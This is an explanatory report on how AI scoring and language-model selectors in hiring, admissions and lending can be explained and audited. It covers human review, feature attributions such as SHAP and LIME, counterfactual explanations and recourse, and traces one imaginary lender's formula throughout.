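# Understanding AI Decisions in Hiring, Admissions and Credit: What Explanations, Records and Audits Can Show

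## How AI selection works and what it means to trace a decision

Employers, universities and lenders often receive more applications than their staff can read closely, and many now use an AI system, the *selector*, to score, rank or screen applicants. Some selectors are statistical models that turn the answers on a form into a number. Others are language models, the technology behind chatbots, which produce an assessment of a CV or essay. The *operator* is the employer, university or lender that uses the selector, often bought from a *vendor*. A *reviewer*, such as a recruiter, admissions reader or loan officer, may then make the decision after seeing the selector's output.

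A rejected applicant, a reviewer about to act on the output, and an auditor checking thousands of decisions may want to know how the selector reached its conclusions. They don't all want the same thing from the answer, and what anyone can tell them depends partly on where in the process the rejection happened.

### From intake to notice

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) describes a general design for a CV screener built on a language model. At intake, software collects the application and prepares it for assessment. The selector then evaluates it against the job requirements and the employer's screening rules, and returns a recommendation. This may be a decision to shortlist or reject, a score out of 100, a checklist of qualifications, or a comparison with other candidates. The system records the output, any stated reasons and the rules in force. Then either a person reviews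 the recommendation or the system acts on it automatically under a rule, and the applicant is told the result.

In practice, people often review only some of the applications. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications that passed through one vendor, pymetrics, between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and a model turned their play into a score between 0 and 1. Under the vendor's standard practice, a score below 0.5 meant "do not recommend", and on average 41.8% of applications scored below that threshold. Each position drew about 2,400 applications, so a hiring manager was unlikely to look at the ones that were not recommended.

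The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), found similar evidence when it spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Employers generally said that hiring managers looked at scores on a dashboard and picked candidates manually. But the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports frequent signs that managers were unlikely to review the lower scorers. The ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies* describes a tool that sends a pre-scripted rejection email to everyone below a pass mark and ranks the rest. Managers interview the top-ranked candidates and reject the others manually, without considering every application. The ICO classes both sets of rejections as automated decisions, even though managers make the second set manually.

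The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many employers are probably relying on solely automated decisions somewhere in their hiring. These employers volunteered to talk, and the ICO did not audit them. If no person weighed an application, the explanation for a rejection has to come from the selector and the rule that acted on its score.

Some automatic rejections are easy to trace. The ICO's *Key findings* describe yes-or-no "kill questions" at the start of some applications, such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK. A fixed rule removes anyone who gives the wrong answer, so one sentence is enough to explain the rejection.

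### Current uses in hiring, credit and admissions

The ICO found employers using automated tools early in hiring to score and rank candidates from CVs, written answers, games and interview transcripts. According to Computer Weekly, AI agents in LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant search the company's billion-member database for candidates to put before hiring teams. A person can therefore be passed over for a job they never applied for, and may not be notified.

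Automation has gone further in consumer credit. Upstart, a US company whose models serve more than 100 banks and credit unions, says that more than 90% of its loans are fully automated, with no human intervention by Upstart. This figure covers only loans that were made, so it doesn't show how often a person reviews applications the model rejects.

Virginia Tech uses AI much more narrowly. The university received 57,622 first-year applications for autumn 2025, and each applicant submits four short essays. Two people used to score every essay. According to Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025), one person and one language model now score each essay, and a second person reads it if their scores differ by more than two points on a 12-point scale. Staff make the final admission decisions. The university's vice provost for enrollment management said the change would save at least 8,000 hours (Gecker, *After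 mass AI college-cheating freakout*, 2025). The model mainly influences whether a second person reads an essay, which the applicant may well never find out.

### Scoring models and language models

A scoring model learns a formula from past cases with known outcomes. Upstart's model learns what tends to go with repayment from more than 100 million repayment events, according to the company's *2025 Annual Report*. What a score means depends on the outcome the vendor chose. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from the gameplay of random people in its database. A high score therefore meant that an applicant played like the current employees. That may or may not go with doing the job well, and Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether it does.

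The pymetrics models always gave the same output for the same input, which makes their decisions easier to trace. The researchers could therefore run applicants through every model, including those for jobs they had never applied to. Each applicant would have received a recommendation from at least one model, although many had received none for the jobs they applied to.

A language model doesn't need a file of past hires. Its developer has already trained it on a vast amount of text, and the operator steers it with written instructions: the job description, the screening rules and the kind of answer wanted. The wording of these instructions can affect the selection in odd ways. Roy and colleagues tested four language models on 210 synthetic CVs. For a software engineering job, one of them, MiniMax-M3, gave a complete CV an average score of 72.0, and 59.5 after the researchers removed three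 required qualifications. When they asked it only to shortlist or reject, it shortlisted both versions every time, so a recruiter who saw only that decision would have had no hint that qualifications were missing.

An AI system can also score the same application differently on different runs. The campaign group Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms in early 2026 and reported in *Humanless Resources?* that one of them, Talenteria, scored the same CV for the same legal job anywhere from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10. The group later set a pass mark of 6, so scores in that range could mean either acceptance or rejection. (Talenteria says it has since updated its models and scoring.) When a system varies like this, an honest explanation to a rejected applicant would include that another run might have let them through.

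A system can combine the two types. Virginia Tech's essay reader is a language model, but Gecker reports that its developers trained it on past applicants' essays and the scoring rubric. It presumably learned something about how earlier human readers scored essays, including any flaws in their judgment.

### An example lender

Real selectors are too large to work through by hand, so it helps to have an imaginary one that isn't. Suppose a lender looks at three facts about each applicant. *I* is 1 if income is adequate, *D* is 1 if debt is low, and *H* is 1 if the applicant's history shows no missed payments. Otherwise each is 0. The lender computes:

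Score = 500 + 40·I + 60·D + 50·H + 40·D·H

It approves anyone who scores at least 620. The last term adds 40 points only when an applicant has both low debt and a clean payment history, so how much a clean history helps depends on the applicant's debt. Real models contain many such interactions, which make their decisions much harder to explain.

Ana has an adequate income (I = 1), high debt (D = 0) and at least one missed payment (H = 0). Her score is 540, and the lender rejects her.

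### Three meanings of "why was I rejected?"

Ana might be asking which inputs changed the output. Her income added 40 points, while her debt and payment history added none. Or she might be asking how the lender computed the result. It started at 500, added 40 and compared the total, 540, with 620. That calculation fits on one line. A language model also carries out a definite calculation, but it involves billions of numbers, and printing them all would explain nothing to Ana.

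Or she might be asking whether the decision was justified, which the formula can't show. That depends partly on whether she really missed a payment or somebody else's debt ended up in her file, and on whether people who score 540 default more often than people who score 620. Answering those questions requires evidence from outside the model. It also depends on whether a payment missed during a hospital stay should count against her at all, which is a question about values.

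Explanations in products tend to mix these meanings. In Privacy International's test, Talenteria gave one candidate 7 out of 10, with a written summary stating that the candidate had less than three years of relevant experience, below the seven needed for a higher score. The summary names an input, but it doesn't show how the text of a CV became a 7 or give any reason to think that the job needs seven years' experience.

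*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) lists "why", "why not", "what if" and "how to" among the questions that explanations can address. A system could answer all four perfectly without showing whether the decision was right.

A reviewer mostly needs to know which inputs mattered, to check them against the application, and enough about the justification to recognise a case that the selector handles badly. Reviewers with a few minutes per file rarely have much use for the arithmetic.

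Applicants need to know the inputs too, because they may be able to correct or change them. Fortune (2026) reports that job seekers are suing Eightfold, a vendor whose customers include Microsoft and PayPal. They allege that it unlawfully kept applicants from viewing and correcting information about themselves. An applicant who wants to contest a decision also needs to know its justification, since an accurate list of inputs may show only that the selector applied a bad rule correctly.

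An auditor needs the most information. To check that a recorded score is genuine, the auditor must be able to rerun the computation with the same version of the selector and the same settings. To judge whether the selector treats people fairly, the auditor must look at many decisions together, at the right level of detail. US guidance flags a selection process when one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most selected group's and the gap is statistically significant. Across all of pymetrics's applications, the models recommended 52.5% of those from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from white applicants, which is within the guideline. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.62% of the positions with enough data, which even an accurate explanation of a single rejection could not have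 shown.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is *faithful* if it names the factors that drove the output, and *plausible* if it sounds convincing. Suppose the lender writes to Ana that her income was too low. This explanation is plausible, since lenders do turn people down for low income, but it is unfaithful, because Ana received every point available for income. It could lead her to look for a better-paid job when her debt and missed payments were what held her score down.

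An explanation can also be faithful and still seem strange. A faithful account of a pymetrics score would have to describe how someone played a set of computer games, and a recruiter might reasonably find that a strange basis for a rejection. The strangeness would be useful information about the selector, and a vendor that revised its explanations until recruiters liked them would remove it.

Faithfulness is much harder to check than plausibility, because it requires a comparison with what the selector actually did. For the example lender, anyone can make that comparison by hand. For a language model, a common substitute is to check whether the stated reasons agree with the decision and the CV. Roy and colleagues ran such a check, but they note that passing it does not show that an explanation matches the model's internal computation. A contradiction between the reasons and the decision is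 good evidence of a problem, while agreement is fairly weak evidence that there isn't one. A model's *chain of thought*, the step-by-step text it writes before its answer, may also fail to match its internal computation.

### Measuring whether someone has understood

Even a faithful explanation achieves little if the person who receives it can't use it. One way to test understanding is to have people predict the output. For example, a tester could show them an explanation of the lender's scoring, describe an applicant with low debt, inadequate income and a missed payment, and ask for the result. Someone who understood the explanation would predict a score of 560 and a rejection.

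A harder test is to predict the effect of a change. Suppose the same applicant turns out never to have missed a payment. Someone who has learned that a clean history is worth 50 points could do quite well on the first test, but here they will predict a score of 610 and another rejection. The applicant actually gains 90 points because the joint term now applies, so the score rises to 650 and the lender approves the loan.

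People can also try to spot an error. For example, they might review a file in which an applicant with adequate income, low debt and a missed payment has scored 640. The correct score is 600, so the lender has approved a loan it should have refused under its own rule. This test is probably the closest to a reviewer's job, since much of the reason for having a reviewer is to catch mistakes.

Asking people whether they feel informed measures their satisfaction with an explanation. The reviews that Zhang and colleagues draw on treat this separately from users' mental models of the system and their performance on a task. In *Creating Healthy Friction*, Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev collected both users' ratings and their task results. They asked 30 people (ten job candidates, ten recruiters and ten company representatives) to match candidates with vacancies, using a recommender that explained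 its suggestions in text, bar charts and graphs. Everyone did the task twice, once with real explanations and once with random ones. The real explanations did not make people significantly faster or more accurate. Ratings of trust, usefulness and transparency were higher for the real explanations, but not significantly.

With 30 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit, and picking a good match is not the same as understanding the recommender. The interviews may be more informative. Participants said they found the explanations helpful, but they relied largely on their own knowledge and intuition, and often ignored the explanations or interpreted them differently than intended. Schellingerhout and colleagues also cite earlier work in which lay users rated explanations favorably without properly understanding them, and they warn that bar charts of each factor's weight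 can give a false sense of understanding.

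## Reading a scoring model and dividing a score among its inputs

An operator that wants to trace its scores can choose a model simple enough to read, or use a more complicated one and work out afterwards how much each input contributed to a particular score.

### Models simple enough to read

A *scorecard* is a list of facts with points attached. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) reproduces one that predicts whether someone leaving prison will be arrested again within three years. It adds or subtracts one point for each of five facts about age and previous arrests. A total of −1 means a predicted risk of 11.9%, and a total of 4 means 95.3%. An algorithm chose the facts and the points, but anyone can calculate a score by hand.

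Lenders have used scorecards for decades. Most are *additive* models, in which each input contributes an amount that doesn't depend on the other inputs, and the score is the sum of these amounts. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* that these scores are easy to explain. If one applicant gets 30 points for payment history and another gets 10, payment history accounts for 20 points of the gap between their scores, whatever else is in their files.

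A conventional scorecard is too simple to adjust the weight of one input in light of the others. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives the example of someone who is using 85% of their available credit. The scorecard treats that figure as the same evidence of risk whether the person has a fifteen-year file with no missed payments or a two-year file with recent ones. The example lender's formula partly avoids this problem by including a joint term for debt and payment history, and it is still readable.

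### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks organisations should use readable models for high-stakes decisions and stop trying to explain *black boxes*, models that are too complicated to follow or that their owners keep secret. She mainly argues that a separate explanation of a black box can't be completely faithful, because an explanation that reproduced everything the model computes would be the model, and nobody would need the original. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, its reader doesn't know which 10% of cases it gets wrong.

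An explanation can predict a model's outputs well while naming the wrong inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in their model, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race could produce similar scores to one that uses only age and criminal history. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through these correlations.

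Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful inputs, such as the columns of a loan application. On data from Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and previous offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors. A long questionnaire also gives staff more chances to make typing mistakes. Rudin calculates that if they get 1% of the entries wrong, more than half of COMPAS forms will contain an error.

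She proposes that the law forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. This could rule out some credit scoring models. Her weaker proposal is that anyone who introduces a black box should have to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. If-then rules and scorecards take little computing power to run once built, so the weaker proposal seems hard to object to. It would replace a general argument about trade-offs between accuracy and readability with a measured comparison for the product being sold.

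Rudin's case for readable models is harder to make in hiring. *Explainable AI in employment decision-making* (Fabeyo, 2025) reviews 22 works and reports that decision trees and other readable models often predict less well on employers' data, which has a very large number of variables. CVs and essays are also free text, not columns of data. Rudin has worked with messy text, though, on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data included free-text repair tickets and accounting records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. The larger gains came from reading the models, noticing problems in the data and fixing them, and the most accurate models at the end were simple ones.

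That took a lot of skilled work, though, and a repair ticket covers a much narrower range of subjects than a personal essay. Someone would have to decide in advance what to extract from each essay, and the rest would never reach the model. I doubt evidence from courts and power cables can show how much accuracy an employer would lose.

To understand a scoring formula, a reader must also understand its inputs. Fabeyo describes pymetrics as using interpretable models, but their coefficients would apply to measurements of gameplay, which mean little to a recruiter.

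### Whether people catch a readable model's mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 people recruited online, that tested whether people notice a model's errors more easily when they can see how it works. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model had either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants could see either its formula or only the predicted price. The two models gave the same prediction for nearly every apartment, so differences in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

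In the first experiment, people who saw the two-input formula were the best at predicting the model's prices. But they were no more likely to follow the model on ordinary apartments, even though it was more accurate than they were. Then the researchers showed everyone an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so its price was far too high. People who could see the formula stayed closer to that price than people who couldn't. A second experiment with lower prices gave much the same result.

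The researchers suspected that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they knew there was a model, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes. The fourth experiment tested the idea more directly by warning some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those participants, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

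The participants were lay people pricing apartments, and a loan officer who uses the same scorecard every day may well do better. The readable model also helped the researchers, who could see its large coefficient on bathrooms and work out what sort of apartment it would misprice. So readability may help an auditor who has time to look for weaknesses more than it helps a reviewer looking at one file and its score.

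### Shapley values, SHAP and LIME

When a model is too complicated to read, the most common kind of explanation is a *feature attribution*, which gives each input a positive or negative share of the score. Many attribution methods use a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the gains of a joint project among its participants.

For a loan, the procedure starts with a *baseline*, the file of some other applicant. The software replaces that applicant's values with Ana's, one input at a time, and records how much the score moves at each step. Since the movement can depend on the order of the replacements, it goes through every possible order and takes the average for each input. In symbols, the share of input k is:

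φ(k) = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that doesn't include k. The term v(S) is the score of a file that has Ana's values for the inputs in S and the baseline's values for the others. The final bracket is the change in score when k switches from the baseline's value to Ana's. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before k.

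Ana has adequate income, high debt and at least one missed payment, and she scored 540. The baseline is an approved applicant with adequate income, low debt and a clean payment history, who scores 690. Income is the same in both files, so its share of the gap is 0. If debt switches to Ana's level first, the score falls by 100, from 690 to 590, because the bonus for having both low debt and a clean history is also lost. If debt switches after payment history, the score falls by only 60, so debt's share is the average, 80. Switching payment history lowers the score by 90 if it comes first and by 50 if it comes second, so its share is 70. The two shares add up to the whole gap of 150 points.

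Now compare Ana with someone who has inadequate income, high debt and a clean history, and who scores 550.

| Input | Share against the applicant scoring 690 | Share against the applicant scoring 550 |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0 | +40 |
| Debt | −80 | 0 |
| Missed payments | −70 | −50 |
| Total | −150 | −10 |

Debt was the leading reason for Ana's low score, and now it isn't a reason at all. Neither Ana nor the model has changed.

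SHAP, a version of Shapley's rule, averages over many other applicants instead of using one. The result still depends on a baseline, because somebody has to choose those applicants. The calculation also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Three inputs require scores for eight files, and twenty would require more than a million, so software often relies on shortcuts and approximations.

LIME, the other method that dominates the hiring research Fabeyo reviewed, makes many slightly altered copies of an application, runs them through the model, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. Suppose each copy of Ana's file changed only one input. LIME would find that low debt is worth 60 points and a clean history 50, and its formula would predict a score of 650 if she had both, but the model would give her 690. Nair and colleagues object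 to using LIME for credit rejections because of this kind of error. They argue that a rejected applicant and an approved one may be so far apart that no single linear formula fits the model between them.

### Choosing whom to compare the applicant with

Both columns of Ana's table are correct. The left column explains why she scored 150 points lower than someone with everything in order. The right column explains why she scored 10 points lower than someone the lender would also have rejected, which probably isn't what she wanted to know.

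An approved applicant is a more sensible baseline, but there are several ways to choose one. Nair and colleagues, who worked at the bank Wells Fargo, discuss options including a typical applicant and the nearest point at which the model would have approved the application. In their own example they used someone at a favourable level, the 75th percentile, on every input. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue for a baseline near the approval line, because a rejected applicant needs to know where they fell short of the standard for approval, and a comparison with someone well above the line is a poor guide to that.

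This choice of baseline matters little for the example lender. The only other kind of applicant it approves has inadequate income, low debt and a clean history, and scores 650. Against that baseline, Ana gets +40 for income, and her shares for debt and missed payments stay at −80 and −70.

Real lenders have many kinds of applicants near the approval cutoff. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated credit files and compared each rejected applicant with 50 people who had only just passed, chosen either at random from that range or by their similarity to the rejected applicant. Switching between these methods changed the leading reason for 32% of rejected applicants. Removing the fitted model's errors, by replacing it with the simulation's true risk formula, changed the leading reason for only about 7%.

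One of their simulated applicants had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of a credit limit of about $31,000. The random group was also using 53% of its credit on average, but only about half had any delinquency, so delinquency was by far the largest reason. Everyone in the similar group had a delinquency, but they were using only 27% of their credit on average, and credit use became the largest reason. The researchers picked this case because the change was unusually big. Still, a lender could defend using either group, and the applicant would have no way of knowing that the lender had a choice.

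### Splitting a joint effect

Shapley's rule divides any joint effect of two inputs equally between them. In Ana's comparison with the 690-point applicant, it assigned half of the missing 40-point bonus to debt and half to payment history. This is a reasonable way to divide a total, but it can hide the input an applicant most needs to check.

Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and heavy use of credit together add 4 units to an applicant's risk, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 units and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The rule gives 2 units each to credit history and credit use, so a lender that reports the top two reasons will name missed payments and inquiries. If the lender had wrongly recorded heavy credit use, correcting that figure alone would remove all 4 units, but the explanation would give the applicant no reason to check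 it.

Measuring the effect of changing each input by itself isn't a complete solution either. If a penalty applies when either of two things is wrong, and an applicant has both wrong, fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so a one-at-a-time measure would attribute the penalty to neither. Shanklin and colleagues don't propose a general rule to replace Shapley's. They ask lenders to justify their choice by the explanation's purpose, which seems right, though it leaves lenders a lot of freedom.

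### How often the methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

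The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP. The methods disagreed more on German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 inputs, than on COMPAS data with seven inputs. They disagreed about as much or more when the model was a neural network instead of a simpler logistic regression. Disagreement was severe for text. When the methods explained how a model had classified news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top words in the same position. This casts doubt on highlighting words as a way to explain how a selector read a CV.

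Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because the methods measure different things. For Ana's debt, the one-change version of LIME gives 60 points, while Shapley's rule gives 80 against one baseline and 0 against another. All three numbers follow from the lender's formula. But people who use the methods don't seem to choose between them by what they measure. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of the responses the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

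Tests of which explanation is more faithful to the model can also disagree. One test keeps only the inputs that an explanation names and checks whether the model still reaches the same result. Another removes those inputs and checks whether the result changes. Suppose a lender rejects anyone with a bankruptcy or a recent default, and an applicant has both. An explanation that names only the bankruptcy passes the first test, because the bankruptcy is enough for a rejection, but fails the second, because the default is also enough. Shanklin and colleagues prove that tests of these kinds can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

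*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often, which would spare practitioners some confusion. But two methods can agree and both be misleading, so agreement alone is weak evidence that an explanation accurately describes the model.

### Correlated inputs

Inputs that rise and fall together cause a further problem. If salary and bonus are closely correlated, a model can predict about equally well by relying on either. Which one it relies on may depend on random choices during training. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when training can produce models that order such a pair in opposite ways, no ranking can reflect each model, stay the same after retraining, and put all the inputs in order without ties. A ranking that reflects each model has to flip when the model does, so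 it can't stay the same. They also checked the theorem by computer.

To see how much this could matter for applicants, the researchers simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income and three unrelated inputs, then trained 25 models that differed only in their random choices. For 43.2% of the 6,602 denied applicants, the top reason for denial depended on which model was used. The most common swap was between salary and bonus. A person told that their bonus was too small could have been told about their salary instead if the lender had trained the model with different random choices.

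Caraker and colleagues, however, found no unstable pairs in 32,581 real loans from Lending Club, a US lending company. Some inputs were strongly correlated, but one of each correlated pair was clearly more important than the other. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) reports a similar pattern for credit card defaults in Taiwan, where the strongest and weakest inputs kept their ranks across models while those in the middle changed rank. An applicant's top reason may therefore be fairly reliable when one problem dominates the file, but the third or fourth reason deserves less confidence.

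Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging attributions over 25 or more models and reporting ties where inputs are interchangeable. In their simulation, this made every top reason stable. But the average describes all the models, and the lender may have used only one of them to reject the applicant. If that model relied on salary, reporting a tie between salary and bonus would be stable but not quite faithful to the model used. Lenders could avoid this mismatch by also averaging the models' scores when they make the decision.

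When inputs are correlated, mixing two people's values can also create an applicant who couldn't exist. A credit file contains a balance, a limit and the percentage of the limit in use, and replacing only one of them makes the three figures inconsistent. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this by replacing all three together, but they then get one share of the score for "revolving credit" as a whole, which doesn't show whether the balance was too high or the limit too low.

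A developer can also make attributions misleading on purpose, according to earlier research that Krishna and colleagues cite.

### What an attribution can't show about a change

An input's positive share does not reliably show that more of that input would raise the score further. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for a large family of methods that includes SHAP. These methods are *complete*, meaning that the shares add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's average score. They are also *linear*, meaning that if the model adds up separate contributions from its inputs, each input gets the share it would get if the method considered its contribution alone.

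An input's attribution doesn't show whether increasing that input would raise or lower the score. Suppose one model awards 20 points for each of an applicant's first five years at the same address and takes away 10 for each further year, while another awards 5 points for every year. Under both models, someone who has been there ten years scores 50 points more than a newcomer, so with the newcomer as the baseline, both give an attribution of +50. But another year at the address would lower the applicant's score by 10 points under the first model and raise it by 5 under the second.

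The theorem shows more generally that if the model could be any member of a sufficiently flexible class, no method of inference from the attribution alone is guaranteed to do better than random guessing about how the score responds to a change in an input. The same is true of whether the score responds at all, so an input with a share of zero may still affect the score.

The result assumes that the input can vary over a range around the applicant's value, that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the model class is flexible enough to bend in many places, as neural networks of reasonable size are. The theorem doesn't apply when the model is known to be linear, and it doesn't cover the example lender, whose inputs are all 0 or 1. It is a worst-case guarantee, so it doesn't show that attributions usually fail in practice. But Bilodeau and colleagues also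 found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets, so the problem isn't confined to models built to make attributions fail.

They advise deciding exactly what you want to know and then querying the model directly. If Ana wants to know how lower debt would affect her score, the lender can reduce the debt figure in her file and run the model again.

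## Showing what change would have altered the outcome

A *counterfactual explanation* states what change in the inputs would have produced a different outcome. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving one to everyone who receives an automated decision, favourable or not. In the paper's example, a lender tells a rejected applicant that their income was £30,000 and that they would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. This doesn't require the applicant to understand the model or the lender to disclose it.

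### What would have to change for Ana

Ana scored 540 and needed 620. Her income is already adequate, which leaves two inputs to change.

| Change to Ana's file | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Low debt | 600 | Rejected |
| No missed payments | 590 | Rejected |
| Both | 690 | Approved |

Ana's counterfactual, the file that would have been approved, has both low debt and no missed payments. Debt had the largest Shapley share of her shortfall compared with the 690-point applicant, so an explanation that gave only the main reason for her rejection would leave out the missed payments. If the lender told Ana only about her debt, she could spend a year paying it off, apply again and be rejected again.

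Counterfactuals also leave things out. This lender approves everyone with low debt and a clean history, whatever they earn, so the nearest counterfactual never includes income, even though income is worth 40 points. That omission doesn't matter to an applicant who only wants to be approved. But *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) points out that lenders also set interest rates, and getting a low rate may require quite different changes from getting approved at a high one.

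### Searching for the nearest approved file

With three yes-or-no inputs, the lender can try every possible file. For larger models, Wachter and colleagues search for the altered file x′ that minimises:

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

In this formula, x is the applicant's real file, x′ is the altered file, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered file, and y′ is the score the applicant needs. The first term penalises any gap between these two scores, and d measures how far the altered file is from the real one. The software raises λ, the weight on the first term, until the model's score is close enough to y′. The search can get stuck on a mediocre answer, so the software runs it from several random starting points and keeps the best result.

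The answer depends heavily on how d measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest:

d(x, x′) = Σ |x(k) − x′(k)| / MAD(k)

MAD(k) is the median absolute deviation of input k, a measure of how much people typically differ on it. Dividing by it makes a change in an input count for less when people vary widely on that input. Adding up absolute differences tends to concentrate the change in a few inputs, which makes the explanation shorter.

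To show how much this matters, they trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, previous grade-point average and score on the LSAT, the entrance exam. Then they asked what would give each student an average prediction. For one white student with a below-average prediction, three distances gave these answers:

| | Grade-point average | LSAT score |
|---|---|---|
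| Student's real file | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| Squared differences, unscaled | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared differences, scaled by spread | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute differences, scaled by MAD | 2.7 | 34.9 |

The first answer is absurd, since US grade-point averages normally stop at about 4. It arose because the unscaled distance counted one grade point the same as one exam point, although exam scores vary far more.

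Even a sensible scale is somewhat arbitrary. Barocas and colleagues imagine one lender whose data make a year in the same job equivalent to $5,000 of income, and a competitor whose data make it equivalent to $10,000. The two lenders could give the same applicant different advice for that reason alone, and neither figure reflects how hard the applicant would find it to earn more. The pilot study in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that widely used measures matched people's preferences poorly.

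The law school example also produced evidence of bias. For both black students shown, the nearest counterfactual included changing their race to white, so the model's prediction depended on race. The white students' counterfactuals came from the same model but did not change their race, so a counterfactual that doesn't mention race is no evidence that race was irrelevant.

### Changes a person can actually make

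Ana can pay off debt, but she can't undo a missed payment. If the record of it is wrong, she can have it corrected. Otherwise she has to wait until the lender stops counting it.

In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) define *recourse* as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering inputs they can act on. Their software lists several options and searches only for changes that are possible, which excludes lowering one's age or losing a PhD. In their example, a rejected applicant could cut their credit cards from five to three, reduce their debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or open both a savings account and a retirement account.

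For linear models, the software can also prove that no change an applicant could make would lead to approval. That applicant will keep getting rejected for as long as the lender uses the model. Ustun and colleagues show that this can happen even with a simple, readable model if it uses an input that people can't change. A lender could run this check before adopting a model, since the model's accuracy doesn't show whether rejected applicants could ever get approved.

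The model is enough to state what would have changed the outcome, but *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) explains that advising someone what to do also requires knowing how the inputs affect each other. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) gives the example of a lender that approves a loan when salary plus five times bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 falls short. If only one input changes, they need a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a raise to $85,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance, and 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000. The applicant therefore needs a raise of $10,000 instead of the $25,000 in the counterfactual that changes salary alone.

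Advice can also fail when changing one input changes another. Barocas and colleagues describe someone who learns that a higher income would get them a loan and moves to a better-paid job. The move resets their length of employment, which the model also uses, so they may be rejected again. The explanation left out length of employment because that input didn't need to change.

Lenders rarely know exactly how such inputs affect each other. In *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove that nobody can guarantee that a recommended action will change the decision without knowing the true equations for these effects. They propose recommending actions that will probably work.

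Wachter and colleagues deliberately left causal relationships out of their counterfactuals. They argue that accurate causal models are hard to build, and that one important use of counterfactuals is to help people find errors in their data. If a lender has copied down the wrong bank balance, correcting it won't alter the applicant's salary, so it makes sense to treat the two separately. A counterfactual that helps an applicant check their file can therefore still be a poor guide to what they should do next.

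### Several routes and several models

Suppose the lender lowered its cutoff to 590. Ana could then get the loan with one change, either lower debt or a clean payment history, and somebody would have to decide which to tell her about. Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several counterfactuals, which lets applicants use what they know about their own lives. But Barocas and colleagues note that an applicant given enough counterfactuals could work out the model, which many lenders want to keep secret. If the lender offers only one, it can choose the one that makes it the most money.

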